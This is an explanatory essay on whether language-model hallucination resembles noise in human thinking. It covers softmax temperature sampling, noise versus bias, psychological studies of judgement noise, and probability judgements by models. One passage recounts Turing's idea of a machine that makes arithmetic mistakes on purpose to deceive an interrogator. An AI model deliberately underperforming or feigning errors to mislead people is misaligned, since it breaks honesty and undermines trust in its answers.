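# Language model hallucination and the noise in human thinking: what the analogy shows

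## The claim, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns in the vast body of human writing it was trained on. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Asking the same question twice can produce answers that differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Some answers are false but just as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call a fluent statement a *hallucination* when it is false or when its supposed source does not support it.

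People's answers also vary. A teacher who marks the same essay in March and again in May may well give it two different grades. *Noise* is this variation in answers when the question and the available information stay the same. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging many answers to the same question, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy. People also misremember, and some *confabulate*, which in psychology means giving a false account without intending to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. Writers on AI have borrowed the word and use it in several senses.

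Some writers see language model hallucination and the noise in human thinking as the same phenomenon. They reason that if human thought is noisy and fallible, and benefits from being so, a model's hallucinations might play the same role as that noise, or even help creativity as the noise is said to do.

Someone asked for a cousin's birthday might say 14 May, and a month later say 16 May. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Both the person and the model answer wrongly, without hesitation, and give a different date when asked again. But the person's two dates are close together, presumably because the person draws on a real memory,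 while the model's three are spread over half the year.

Several writers have argued that people make things up much as language models do. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, said in a talk that such confabulations "are exactly what people do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribes the remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* in order to dispute it. *A quick remark on so-called “hallucinations” in LLMs and humans* (Benzon, 2023) goes further than Hinton, arguing that making things up is people's natural way of talking, and that they anchor their speech in observable facts because doing so helps them deal with one another. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It treats hallucination as part of any intelligence that infers from incomplete data, and as a drawback that comes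 with its creativity. Barros ran no experiment and bases the argument on a comparison of 75 published articles, 35 about people and 40 about AI.

Marcus objects that people say untrue things for many reasons (they lie, misremember, fail to think something through, or are on drugs) and that none of these happens in a model. He writes in *Humans versus Machines* that models' errors come from "a different underlying process". He may be right, and Barros could still be partly right, because it isn't obvious that they are arguing about the same relation.

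### What "simulate" could mean

The claim that hallucinations simulate human noise might mean only that the model's answers have the same statistics as people's answers. We could test this by asking a thousand people to guess the height of a building, asking a model the same question a thousand times, and comparing the two sets of guesses. If they have the same average, the same spread and the same clustering at round numbers, the model simulates the people in this sense, whatever goes on inside it.

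Or it might mean that hallucinations play the role that noise plays in a mind. Suppose noise sometimes leads a person to drop a familiar solution and try one they haven't tried before. Hallucinations would play that role if they did the same for a model, even if none of them looked like a human mistake.

The most ambitious reading is that similar processes produce both hallucination and the noise in human thinking, which is why the two sets of guesses match. Marcus attacks this reading, which is also the hardest to test. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes experiments in which models sometimes reached outcomes that looked human but came from different mechanisms. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) shows one way to look beyond outcomes. Its experiments condition a model on records of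 one author's thinking and compare the result with a control that uses other authors' records. If the other authors' records worked as well, the model would not have captured anything specific to how that author thinks.

Evidence for one reading does not count as evidence for the others. Similar statistics would be unsurprising if two things shared a process, but unrelated processes can also produce them. Two things can also fill the same role without sharing a process or having similar statistics.

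### How a model turns scores into words

A language model works in *tokens*, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, which is the question plus any of the answer already written, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the arithmetic in *The Token Not Taken*. The model reduces the text so far to a long list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list, fixed since training. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant for that token. The score is high when the two lists line up.

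Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the denominator sums over all the tokens. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and only three tokens can come next: "Monday" with a score of 2, "Tuesday" with 1 and "Friday" with 0. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=2$ the formula halves every score before taking exponentials. These become 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so "Monday" is still the most likely token but by a smaller margin.

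Now suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the scores are 10 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Nice". Doubling the temperature hardly changes the probability of choosing "Paris".

| Scores | Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
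| 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

This is because the odds between any two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores, divided by the temperature: $p_i/p_j = \exp((z_i-z_j)/T)$. With a gap of 1, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 cuts the odds from 2.7 to 1 down to 1.6 to 1. With a gap of 8, the odds fall much further, from about 3,000 to 1 to 55 to 1, but the higher-scoring token is still far more likely. So at ordinary settings, raising the temperature adds more randomness to choices that were already close than to those with a clear leader.

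The program then picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Hydari and Iqbal picture this as a line from 0 to 1, divided into one stretch per token. In the meeting example at $T=1$, "Monday" covers 0 to 0.67, "Tuesday" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "Friday" covers the rest. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.80 gives "Tuesday". The program adds the token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

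Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up over many steps. If the most likely token has a 98 percent chance at every step, a 100-token answer has only about a 13 percent chance of using the most likely token every time. Each chosen token becomes part of the text for the next step, so one unusual draw can change the rest of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in a customer-service system, such a change can determine whether the system checks an account or escalates the case to a human.

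*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. The formula approaches this behaviour as the temperature approaches zero. At exactly zero it would divide by zero, so software that offers that setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it. Greedy text can get repetitive, which is one reason to sample. Intermediate methods sample from only the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some threshold. This keeps the program from drawing any of the thousands of unlikely tokens that each have a tiny chance but together may have a noticeable one.

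With the weights, the text and the computing conditions fixed, a language model calculates the same scores every time. Randomness enters afterwards, in the draw, and even that is repeatable, because a pseudo-random number generator started from the same seed produces the same sequence. Commercial services show some variation that no seed removes, because the way their machines group requests and round numbers can shift the probabilities slightly. But one can remove the deliberate randomness without changing the model, and nobody has an equivalent way to remove the noise from a person's thinking. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that temperature changes how widely the program explores the probabilities but not what the model has learned.

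The word "temperature" comes from physics, as a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains. The Boltzmann distribution, which has almost the same form as the softmax, describes how a hot system spreads over its possible energy states while a cold one settles near the lowest. Economists also use the formula to model how people choose among several options. The formula describes how often each outcome occurs, so the fact that it fits molecules, shoppers and tokens reveals very little about what produces the outcomes in each case.

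### A random draw is not a false statement

The softmax calculation does not depend on whether an answer is true. If the meeting in the earlier example is on Monday, sampling at $T=1$ gives the wrong day about one time in three and greedy decoding is always right, so the random draw causes the errors. If the meeting is on Tuesday, greedy decoding is always wrong, although it involves no randomness. Sampling is right about one time in four, so the only correct answers come from the draw.

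Real models show the same separation between noise and bias. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The answers vary, so there is noise. But an average of 2s and 3s can't be 1, so there is also bias, and the bias makes every answer false.

A cleaner test is to use greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, under both greedy decoding and sampling. They then set each question in a context meant to bring out mistakes, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer. Between 10 and 40 percent of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the measure, came with high certainty,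 meaning that the model gave the false answer a large share of the probability. Many of the same questions also produced high-certainty errors in a second context, about two students preparing for a test. For one model, the two sets of errors overlapped by 27 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

These were small models from 2024, so the percentages are probably not a good guide to current ones, but the distinction only requires that such cases exist. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, sorts false answers into a grid by whether the model has the right answer stored and whether it is certain of the wrong one. These cases make up one cell of that grid. An unlucky draw is a natural explanation only for the half where the model is uncertain.

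Both critics and supporters of the analogy often conflate random sampling with false output. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, argues that "hallucination" is a bad metaphor because a model has no perceptions to go wrong and is merely mistaken. The essay also calls hallucinations "the price we pay for the stochasticity of a model", but randomness cannot be the only cause if greedy decoding produces them too. Barros lists random sampling among the causes of hallucination, along with gaps in the training data and the lack of any check against the world, but then treats hallucination as a single thing.

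*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, from Astral Codex Ten, holds that AIs say false things "for the same reason you do", and compares them to a pupil who does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question and fills in bubble C. This is a good comparison for guessing, but a pupil who always fills in C is not noisy, and would give the same wrong answers each time they took the same test. So even if the comparison holds, it likens hallucination to a human policy for dealing with ignorance, not to the noise in human thinking.

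### Turing's mistaken machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing treated mistakes and randomness separately. He imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing wrote that a machine programmed for this game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator", because perfect accuracy would give it away. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after half a minute, gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and a person would get 105621 by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. Turing does not comment on the error, so it may be a joke, an illustration or an accident.

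A machine of this kind could match human errors very closely, but it would do so by predicting which errors a person would make, which is not how people make them.

Elsewhere in the paper Turing describes a digital computer with a random element, whose instructions include throwing a die or some electronic equivalent. This has nothing to do with error. Turing also notes that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has such an element, because a program that makes its choices from the digits of pi looks much the same from outside. (A modern pseudo-random generator does the same sort of thing.)

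In one example, a digital computer uses randomness to imitate another machine. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, gives slightly imprecise answers. Asked for the value of pi, a digital computer could pass for one by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart, although only the analyser's errors come from physical imprecision. A language model's decoder samples from a table of probabilities in much the same way as the digital computer.

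Turing thought a learning machine should probably include some randomness, because random trial can be a good way to search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81. The method works because anyone can quickly check candidates and discard the wrong ones.

### The argument in five premises

Written out as an argument, the case for hallucination as a stand-in for human noise needs something like the following.

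1. **Human thought is noisy, and the noise does useful work.** These are two claims, and the first could be true without the second. If noise is only a nuisance, a machine that reproduced it would have gained nothing.

2. **Model answers vary in a similar way.** Sampling guarantees some variation. It does not guarantee the amount or the pattern found in people, and Nanyang Technological University in fact lists low noise among the ways in which models differ from them. A claim about matching statistics stands or falls here and with the next premise.

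3. **Model falsehoods are like human errors.** Barros pairs a person who insists that a war ended in 1920, when it ended in 1918, with a model that credits an author with a book that does not exist. The likeness might lie in which questions go wrong, in what the wrong answers look like, or in why they arise, and a pair of examples cannot show which.

4. **Such error feeds creativity.** Defenders of this premise do not all mean the same thing by "error". Barros means the false statements themselves. Reitz, in *Temperature and Creativity*, means the randomness that temperature lets in, shaped by everything the model has learned, and adds that what separates a brilliant metaphor from a delusion is whether the connection holds up under scrutiny. That is close to Turing's search, where the checking does half the work. Anyone who wants hallucinations to play the role of noise needs this premise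 together with the usefulness of noise in people.

5. **Likeness in output is evidence of likeness in process.** Only the most ambitious reading of "simulate" depends on this. Barros supports it with the thought that brains and language models are both machines for prediction. Against it stands the computer that passes for a differential analyser by drawing from a list, so the premise needs some account of when similar answers do point to a similar source and when they do not.

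## Noise in human judgement

The argument's first premise requires the noise in human thinking to be useful. Psychologists have measured this noise in some detail, but they disagree about whether it is useful.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, compares bias to shots that cluster away from the bull's-eye, and noise to shots that scatter. The scatter would be just as visible if the target had no bull's-eye, so researchers can measure noise even where nobody knows the right answer, or where there isn't one, as with a taste for gambling.

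The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the case of a fingerprint analyst who sees the same print twice, with nothing else to go on, and calls it a match once and inconclusive the other time. That is noise. But if someone mentions in between that the ballistics evidence suggests a different conclusion, a change of verdict has a cause in the new information and is not noise. (Kahneman files it under bias.)

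Learning also changes people's answers, but it shifts the average of a person's answers, while noise scatters them around that average. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 100 people solved the same 64 logic puzzles twice, a week apart and without feedback. Performance often improved, so some of the changes were learning. The paper also measures the distance between two sets of answers, on a scale that counts how many features of the chosen conclusions differ. A person's second set was about 9.0 units from their own first set and 11.5 from another person's. People therefore vary around their own positions, and the stable differences between those positions are between-person variability. The distance between a person's own two sets, which includes the effect of learning, was still almost four-fifths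 of the distance between different people's sets.

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the psychological evidence, uses "noise" only for within-person variability. Most of the experiments below concern this kind of noise.

### Where the noise enters

Many models of the mind treat an answer as a fixed response with a random error on top:

$$R = f(S) + \varepsilon$$

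In the model $R = f(S) + \varepsilon$, $S$ is the stimulus, $f$ is whatever the mind reliably does with it, and $R$ is the response. The error $\varepsilon$ averages zero, follows a Gaussian distribution, and is independent of earlier errors. Suppose a screen briefly shows 50 dots and a person's $f$ turns this into 46. If the errors on two occasions are +3 and −5, the person answers 49 and then 41. Averaging many answers would cancel the errors and leave 46, so the bias of −4 is part of $f$.

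The formula adds the noise at the end, but it could enter earlier. *Sensory noise* comes before the thinking. For example, the number of photons that reach the eye from a steady light fluctuates. *Computational noise* arises in the thinking itself. *Response noise* comes after the thinking, as when a finger hits the wrong key. Sanborn and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models in a footnote. Drawing the first token would be response noise, but it becomes computational noise once later scores depend on that token.

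Choices between gambles help to tell these apart, because an experimenter can print the odds and prizes as numerals, which removes nearly all the sensory noise. Even then, when two gambles have similar expected values (the average payout over many plays), people reverse about 25 percent of their choices when they see the same pair again, according to an earlier review that Sanborn and colleagues cite. A person can have a fairly clear preference and still reverse this often. Someone who picks one gamble 85 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will reverse about 25 percent of their choices (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255).

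Some of those reversals might be real changes of preference, since people tend to grow more cautious as they repeat such choices. An analysis that allowed for this still found that more than 14 percent of repeated choices were inconsistent. Another experiment controlled for learning over short and long stretches and found substantial inconsistency even between the 11th and 12th repetitions.

But people rarely reverse their choice when one gamble *dominates* the other. For example, a 15 percent chance of £30 and a 10 percent chance of £10 dominates a 10 percent chance of £30 and a 15 percent chance of £10, because it offers a better chance of £30 and the same chance of winning something. In two experiments with pairs like this, people were inconsistent only 2.39 and 5.48 percent of the time. If slips of the finger caused the reversals seen with other pairs, reversals should be equally common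 here. A large gap in expected value doesn't explain the consistency, since the two gambles are worth £5.50 and £4.50 on average.

Sanborn and colleagues prefer the explanation that the valuation itself varies, so that a person is slightly more or less willing to take risks each time. This variation, which would be computational noise, can change a close choice between a safe and a risky option, but no attitude to risk makes the dominated gamble preferable. Theirs is not the only possible explanation, since people might also have a separate ability to spot dominance.

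### Separating noise from bias inside the mind

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to locate the noise more directly. On each trial a participant saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three a second. A computer drew all the cards in a trial from one of two decks (three in a harder version). Cards in one deck tended to tilt left and cards in the other tended to tilt right, with so much overlap that a single card was weak evidence. The participant then had to say which deck the cards came from. An ideal reasoner would work out how strongly each card favours each deck, add up the evidence, and pick the deck with the largest total.

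The variance of the noise grew almost linearly with the number of cards, as it would if each card added its own small error. If noise entered only at the final choice, there would be as much of it after 2 cards as after 16. Sensory noise would also build up card by card, so the researchers had to rule it out separately. To explain the mistakes, it would have had to blur the tilts by around 20 degrees, but when a second experiment sometimes asked participants to judge only the last card, they could distinguish tilts of 2.4 degrees. In a model that allowed for all three kinds of noise, inference accounted for 89 percent of the variability in the first experiment and 96 percent in the second.

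Errors in inference can also come from bias, however. Someone who always gives too much weight to the latest cards will make the same mistake every time the same cards come up. In a third experiment, the researchers therefore secretly showed every sequence twice, at different points in the session. Bias alone would produce the same choice both times, but noise would often produce different ones. The researchers calculated from how often the choices agreed that all stable biases together accounted for 33 percent of the departure from ideal inference with two decks and 37 percent with three. The other two-thirds or so was random variation, almost all of it in the inference. With two decks, this variation made people lose nearly 30 percent of the information in each card.

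This method is useful because nobody has to list the biases in advance, as long as they stay constant. A slowly drifting bias would be counted as noise, but the control analyses showed no sign of one. The researchers also doubted that fatigue or lack of training explained the noise, since accuracy stayed level throughout. Even so, "random" means only that the variation did not repeat when the same cards were shown again. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, a 2026 paper that compares people's decisions with their confidence in them, lists carry-over from earlier trials and fluctuating arousal among the possible sources of such noise, but does not settle what causes it.

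Noise in other tasks also has random and repeatable components, though not necessarily in the same proportions. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) found both in repeated games in which people choose between gathering information and using what they know. Stengård and van den Berg (2019) caution in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* that a person can follow the right strategy and still do badly by carrying it out imprecisely, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the method was wrong.

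### The shape of the noise

The textbook formula also assumes that each error is independent of the last. In an example with invented numbers, two people each try to tap out one second ten times.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

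Ana's and Ben's answers follow different patterns over time, which their mean and variance don't show, since both average exactly 1.00 with almost the same spread. Ana's last answer is little help in predicting her next one. Ben's answers, which are more like those of real people, are short for five taps and long for the next five. They change by 0.03 or less each time, except for one jump of 0.08.

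Statisticians call these rare jumps a *heavy tail*. Most changes from one answer to the next are small, but large ones are far more common than they would be under a Gaussian curve. In one set of three-second estimates that Sanborn and colleagues describe, changes that would have been three standard deviations from the average under a Gaussian curve were about five away. Under that curve, a change of more than five standard deviations in a given direction would happen about once in 3.5 million taps.

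The long runs are *autocorrelation*, meaning that answers resemble earlier answers. To measure how far back the resemblance reaches, researchers break the series into waves, some rising and falling every few taps and others over hundreds, and calculate the strength, or power, of each. In human data the power typically varies as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the wave's frequency and $\alpha$ is close to 1. This pattern is called *1/f noise*, and in it a wave ten times slower has about ten times the power. If errors were independent, all waves would have equal power ($\alpha = 0$). In a random walk, where each answer is the previous one plus a fresh error, the slower wave would have a hundred times the power ($\alpha = 2$). Human answers fall between these two cases, and each carries traces of much earlier answers.

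In *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022) looked for heavy tails and 1/f noise together. They had 30 people tap out an interval of a third of a second, one second or three seconds hundreds of times. They had 10 others type animal names as they came to mind, and analysed the pauses between names. Both features appeared in 17 of the 30 tappers and 9 of the 10 namers. The combination matters because the standard models of each feature do not produce the other.

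So the simple formula's assumptions of independent, Gaussian errors fail, at least for repeated estimates. If errors persist, two answers given a few seconds apart will tend to agree more than two given in different weeks, so a measure of someone's consistency means little without the interval between answers.

### Noise as a search method

Sanborn and colleagues think this structure is a clue to what the noise is for. They start from the idea that the mind weighs hypotheses by their probability. Doing this exactly would require tracking every possible interpretation of, for example, a blurry photograph, which is infeasible. Statisticians with the same problem use *sampling*, which means they consider a limited number of hypotheses, selected so that probable ones come up more often.

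In *local sampling*, the sampler makes a small random change to its current hypothesis, then decides whether to move using a rule that favours more probable hypotheses. Suppose the current hypothesis is that a photograph shows a cheetah, and the random change suggests a leopard. If the leopard is more probable, the sampler moves to it. If the leopard is half as probable, the sampler moves to it half the time, but always moves back when the cheetah is suggested again. Over a long run, it then spends twice as long on the cheetah as on the leopard, which is the correct proportion, even though it compares only two hypotheses at a time.

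A mind that answered questions by drawing samples would naturally be noisy. If it were asked the same question again, it would draw different samples and could give a different answer. Its answers would also drift, because each sample would start near the last one.

The simplest version tends to get stuck. If the probable hypotheses form separate clusters, small steps rarely cross the gaps. One remedy is to run several samplers at once, some of them on a flatter distribution in which every probability is raised to the power $1/T$. At $T=4$, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 3 to 1, which makes the gaps easier to cross. (Temperature does the same thing to a language model's token probabilities.) The main sampler occasionally swaps positions with one of these samplers and so makes a large jump.

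Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, simulated three sampling methods. When the target was a single bell curve, independent draws gave an $\alpha$ of about 0, a single local sampler gave 1.64, and coupled samplers gave 1.01, close to the human figure. When the target had 15 separate peaks, only the coupled samplers produced heavy-tailed jumps.

The fit to real people is more mixed. In the 2022 experiments, the coupled samplers best described 28 of the 30 tappers, but only three of the ten people who named animals. The single sampler best described the other seven. From the theory, one would expect the reverse, because animal names come in clusters (pets, sea creatures, African animals) of the kind that coupled samplers are built to handle, while guesses at one second have a single peak and don't need them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people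 use the method everywhere because they can never rule out another peak. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

If the account is right, noise helps a person move from an adequate hypothesis to a better one that isn't similar to it. It also helps when the most likely hypothesis would lead to the wrong action. In an example from Sanborn and colleagues, a driver meets a flock of geese crossing the road. Hitting any particular goose is unlikely, but a driver who samples many possibilities will find that enough of them involve hitting a goose to make stopping the right choice. The share of samples that favour an action can also serve as a measure of confidence in it.

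Sanborn and colleagues find it suggestive that AI systems also sample their output. The similarity is loose, though, because a language model's decoder can draw from a complete list of probabilities at each step, whereas local sampling is a method for a mind that never has such a list.

### Noise as a fault or a saving

The older view attributes noise to unreliable neurons. A more recent view treats it as a way to save resources, because precise computation uses more of them and, past some point, the extra accuracy is not worth it. Valentin Wyart, who co-led the card experiments, takes the newer view in a research project that presents decision errors as compromises between accuracy and the resources neural computation requires, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

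In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart describe a categorisation task in which ideal inference scored 87 percent and people scored 77 percent. Biases explain part of such a gap, but imprecise inference can also make people change their minds without good reason.

The accounts differ in some of their predictions. If noise is simply a fault, there is no particular reason to expect 1/f noise or heavy tails, and less noise should always mean better thinking. A cost account predicts that people will be more precise when the task demands it, and it can also predict particular biases. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, a cost on precision pulls people's estimates of probabilities away from the extremes, while a cost on unpredictability makes them underestimate rare events. *Resource-rational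 account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) adds that a reasoner with a cost on precision will in effect keep a fading count of recent events. Their predictions would fluctuate with the latest run of outcomes, which an experimenter who ignored the order of events might well mistake for randomness.

Local sampling predicts that answers will drift with occasional jumps, vary more when time pressure or distraction leaves room for fewer samples, and, for estimates of probability, vary most near the middle of the scale. But samples take time and effort, so a theory that attributes noise to saving effort can explain the effect of time pressure just as well. Both explanations may be right, if sampling is how the brain saves effort. Drugowitsch and colleagues mention sampling as one possible source of the noise they measured, alongside decay of information while the brain holds it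 and a bottleneck in processing cards that arrive quickly. They note that showing the cards faster could distinguish the last two, since it should reduce noise caused by decay and increase noise caused by a bottleneck.

There are other reasons for caution about sampling. *Does sample rate introduce an artifact in spectral analysis of continuous processes?* (2013) points out that 1/f noise appears at every level of the nervous system and in the body's physiology generally, where nobody thinks hypotheses are being weighed, and that its origin in human thought is debated. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that their account has not yet been tested on the perceptual tasks that revealed computational noise, and that it needs extending to preferences, where the 25 percent reversals were found. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*,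 argue that people allow for the noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining evidence. This seems hard to reconcile with a theory in which the mind corrects for its small samples, though it may not refute the theory.

Noise could also be useful for reasons unrelated to sampling. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, found that moderate noise inside artificial neural networks helped them adapt to uncertain conditions. This shows that noise can help a suitably designed system, but it falls far short of showing that human thinking is noisy because noise helps. There is strong evidence that people are noisy and that much of the noise arises in the thinking itself. The idea that this noise is useful remains a plausible conjecture, and its best support comes from experiments in which people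 tapped a key.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein focus more on institutions than on single minds, and in an institution it shouldn't matter which judge or doctor a person gets. They therefore count differences between people as noise too, and divide the total, which they call *system noise*, by source. *Level noise* is the difference between judges' averages, since some judges are harsher overall than others. *Pattern noise* is the variation in how particular judges respond to particular cases, beyond their general severity. *Occasion noise* is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

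*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to cancer treatment, sets out how the pieces combine:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{system noise}^2$$

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Suppose two judges each sentence the same two defendants in March and again in September, using the same files and with no memory of their first decisions. The sentences are invented and given in years.

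| | Burglary, March | Burglary, September | Fraud, March | Fraud, September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge B | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The overall average is 5 years and each judge's average is 2 years away from it, so level noise squared is 4. Judge A is harder on the burglar than on the fraudster (4 years against 2, averaging the two occasions), and Judge B does the opposite (6 against 8). After subtracting each judge's general severity, a difference of 1 year remains in each case, which adds 1 to pattern noise squared. Each individual sentence is also 1 year away from that judge's average for the case. This occasion noise adds another 1, so pattern noise squared is 2 and system noise squared is 6. If the right sentence were 4 years in both cases, there would also be a bias of 1 year, and the mean squared error would be 7.

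An observer who repeatedly questioned only Judge A, and only about the burglary, would see just two answers, 3 and 5. That variation is occasion noise, one-sixth of the total here, so the court would look fairly consistent. Adding the fraud case would show that Judge A treats the two defendants differently, but the observer would need Judge B's answers to tell whether the difference is particular to Judge A or comes from the cases. The observer would also need a second judge to detect level noise and the right answer to detect bias.

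This complicates the test in which a thousand people guess the height of a building and one model guesses a thousand times. The people's guesses vary both because people differ from one another in stable ways and because each person's judgement fluctuates, whereas the model's guesses all come from one respondent. Even a perfect match between the two spreads would therefore not show that the model varies as one person does.

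## Whether repeated model answers vary as human answers do

The argument's second premise is that a model's answers vary in roughly the way people's do. The best support for this comes from probability judgements, where psychologists had already described how people's answers err on average and how they scatter. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same two patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old models.

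### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and technology. For a pair such as rain and cold, they asked each model separate questions about the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other.

Probability theory links these answers. A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy, so coherent answers satisfy

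$$P(\text{rain}) + P(\text{cold but not rain}) - P(\text{rain or cold}) = 0$$

Someone who answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.1 instead of zero. The test has eight such identities. People average about zero on those with as many plus terms as minus terms. They average above zero on those with one extra plus term, like this one, and about twice as far above zero on those with two extra. All four models showed the same ordering, and the larger models generally stayed closer to zero.

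Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times at a temperature of 1 and compared the mean of the five answers with their variance. When people repeatedly judge the probability of the same event, their answers vary most if they average near 0.5 and least if they average near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against mean looks like an upside-down U. The graph for the models' answers had the same shape.

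### One mechanism for both patterns

A psychological theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains both human patterns. It assumes that a person who has to judge the probability of rain calls $N$ days to mind and counts the rainy ones, $x$. A small sample is unreliable, so the person pulls the answer towards the middle, as if the sample had also contained $\beta$ extra rainy days and $\beta$ extra dry ones:

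$$\text{answer} = \frac{x+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

If each imagined day is rainy with probability $\theta$, the answers over many occasions have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta} \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N}{(N+2\beta)^2}\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

With $N=10$ and $\beta=1$, a person who calls 7 rainy days to mind answers 8/12, or 0.67. The next time, the same person might call 5 to mind and answer 0.5.

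| $\theta$ | Mean answer | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

(Above 0.5 the variances fall again in the same way.)

The variance column shows the upside-down U. The values of the identities come from the constant in the mean, $\beta/(N+2\beta)$, which is 1/12 here for every event. The parts that depend on $\theta$ cancel in each identity because the theory assumes the underlying probabilities are coherent. Each plus term still adds 1/12 and each minus term subtracts 1/12, so an identity with one more plus term than minus terms equals 0.083, and one with two more equals 0.167.

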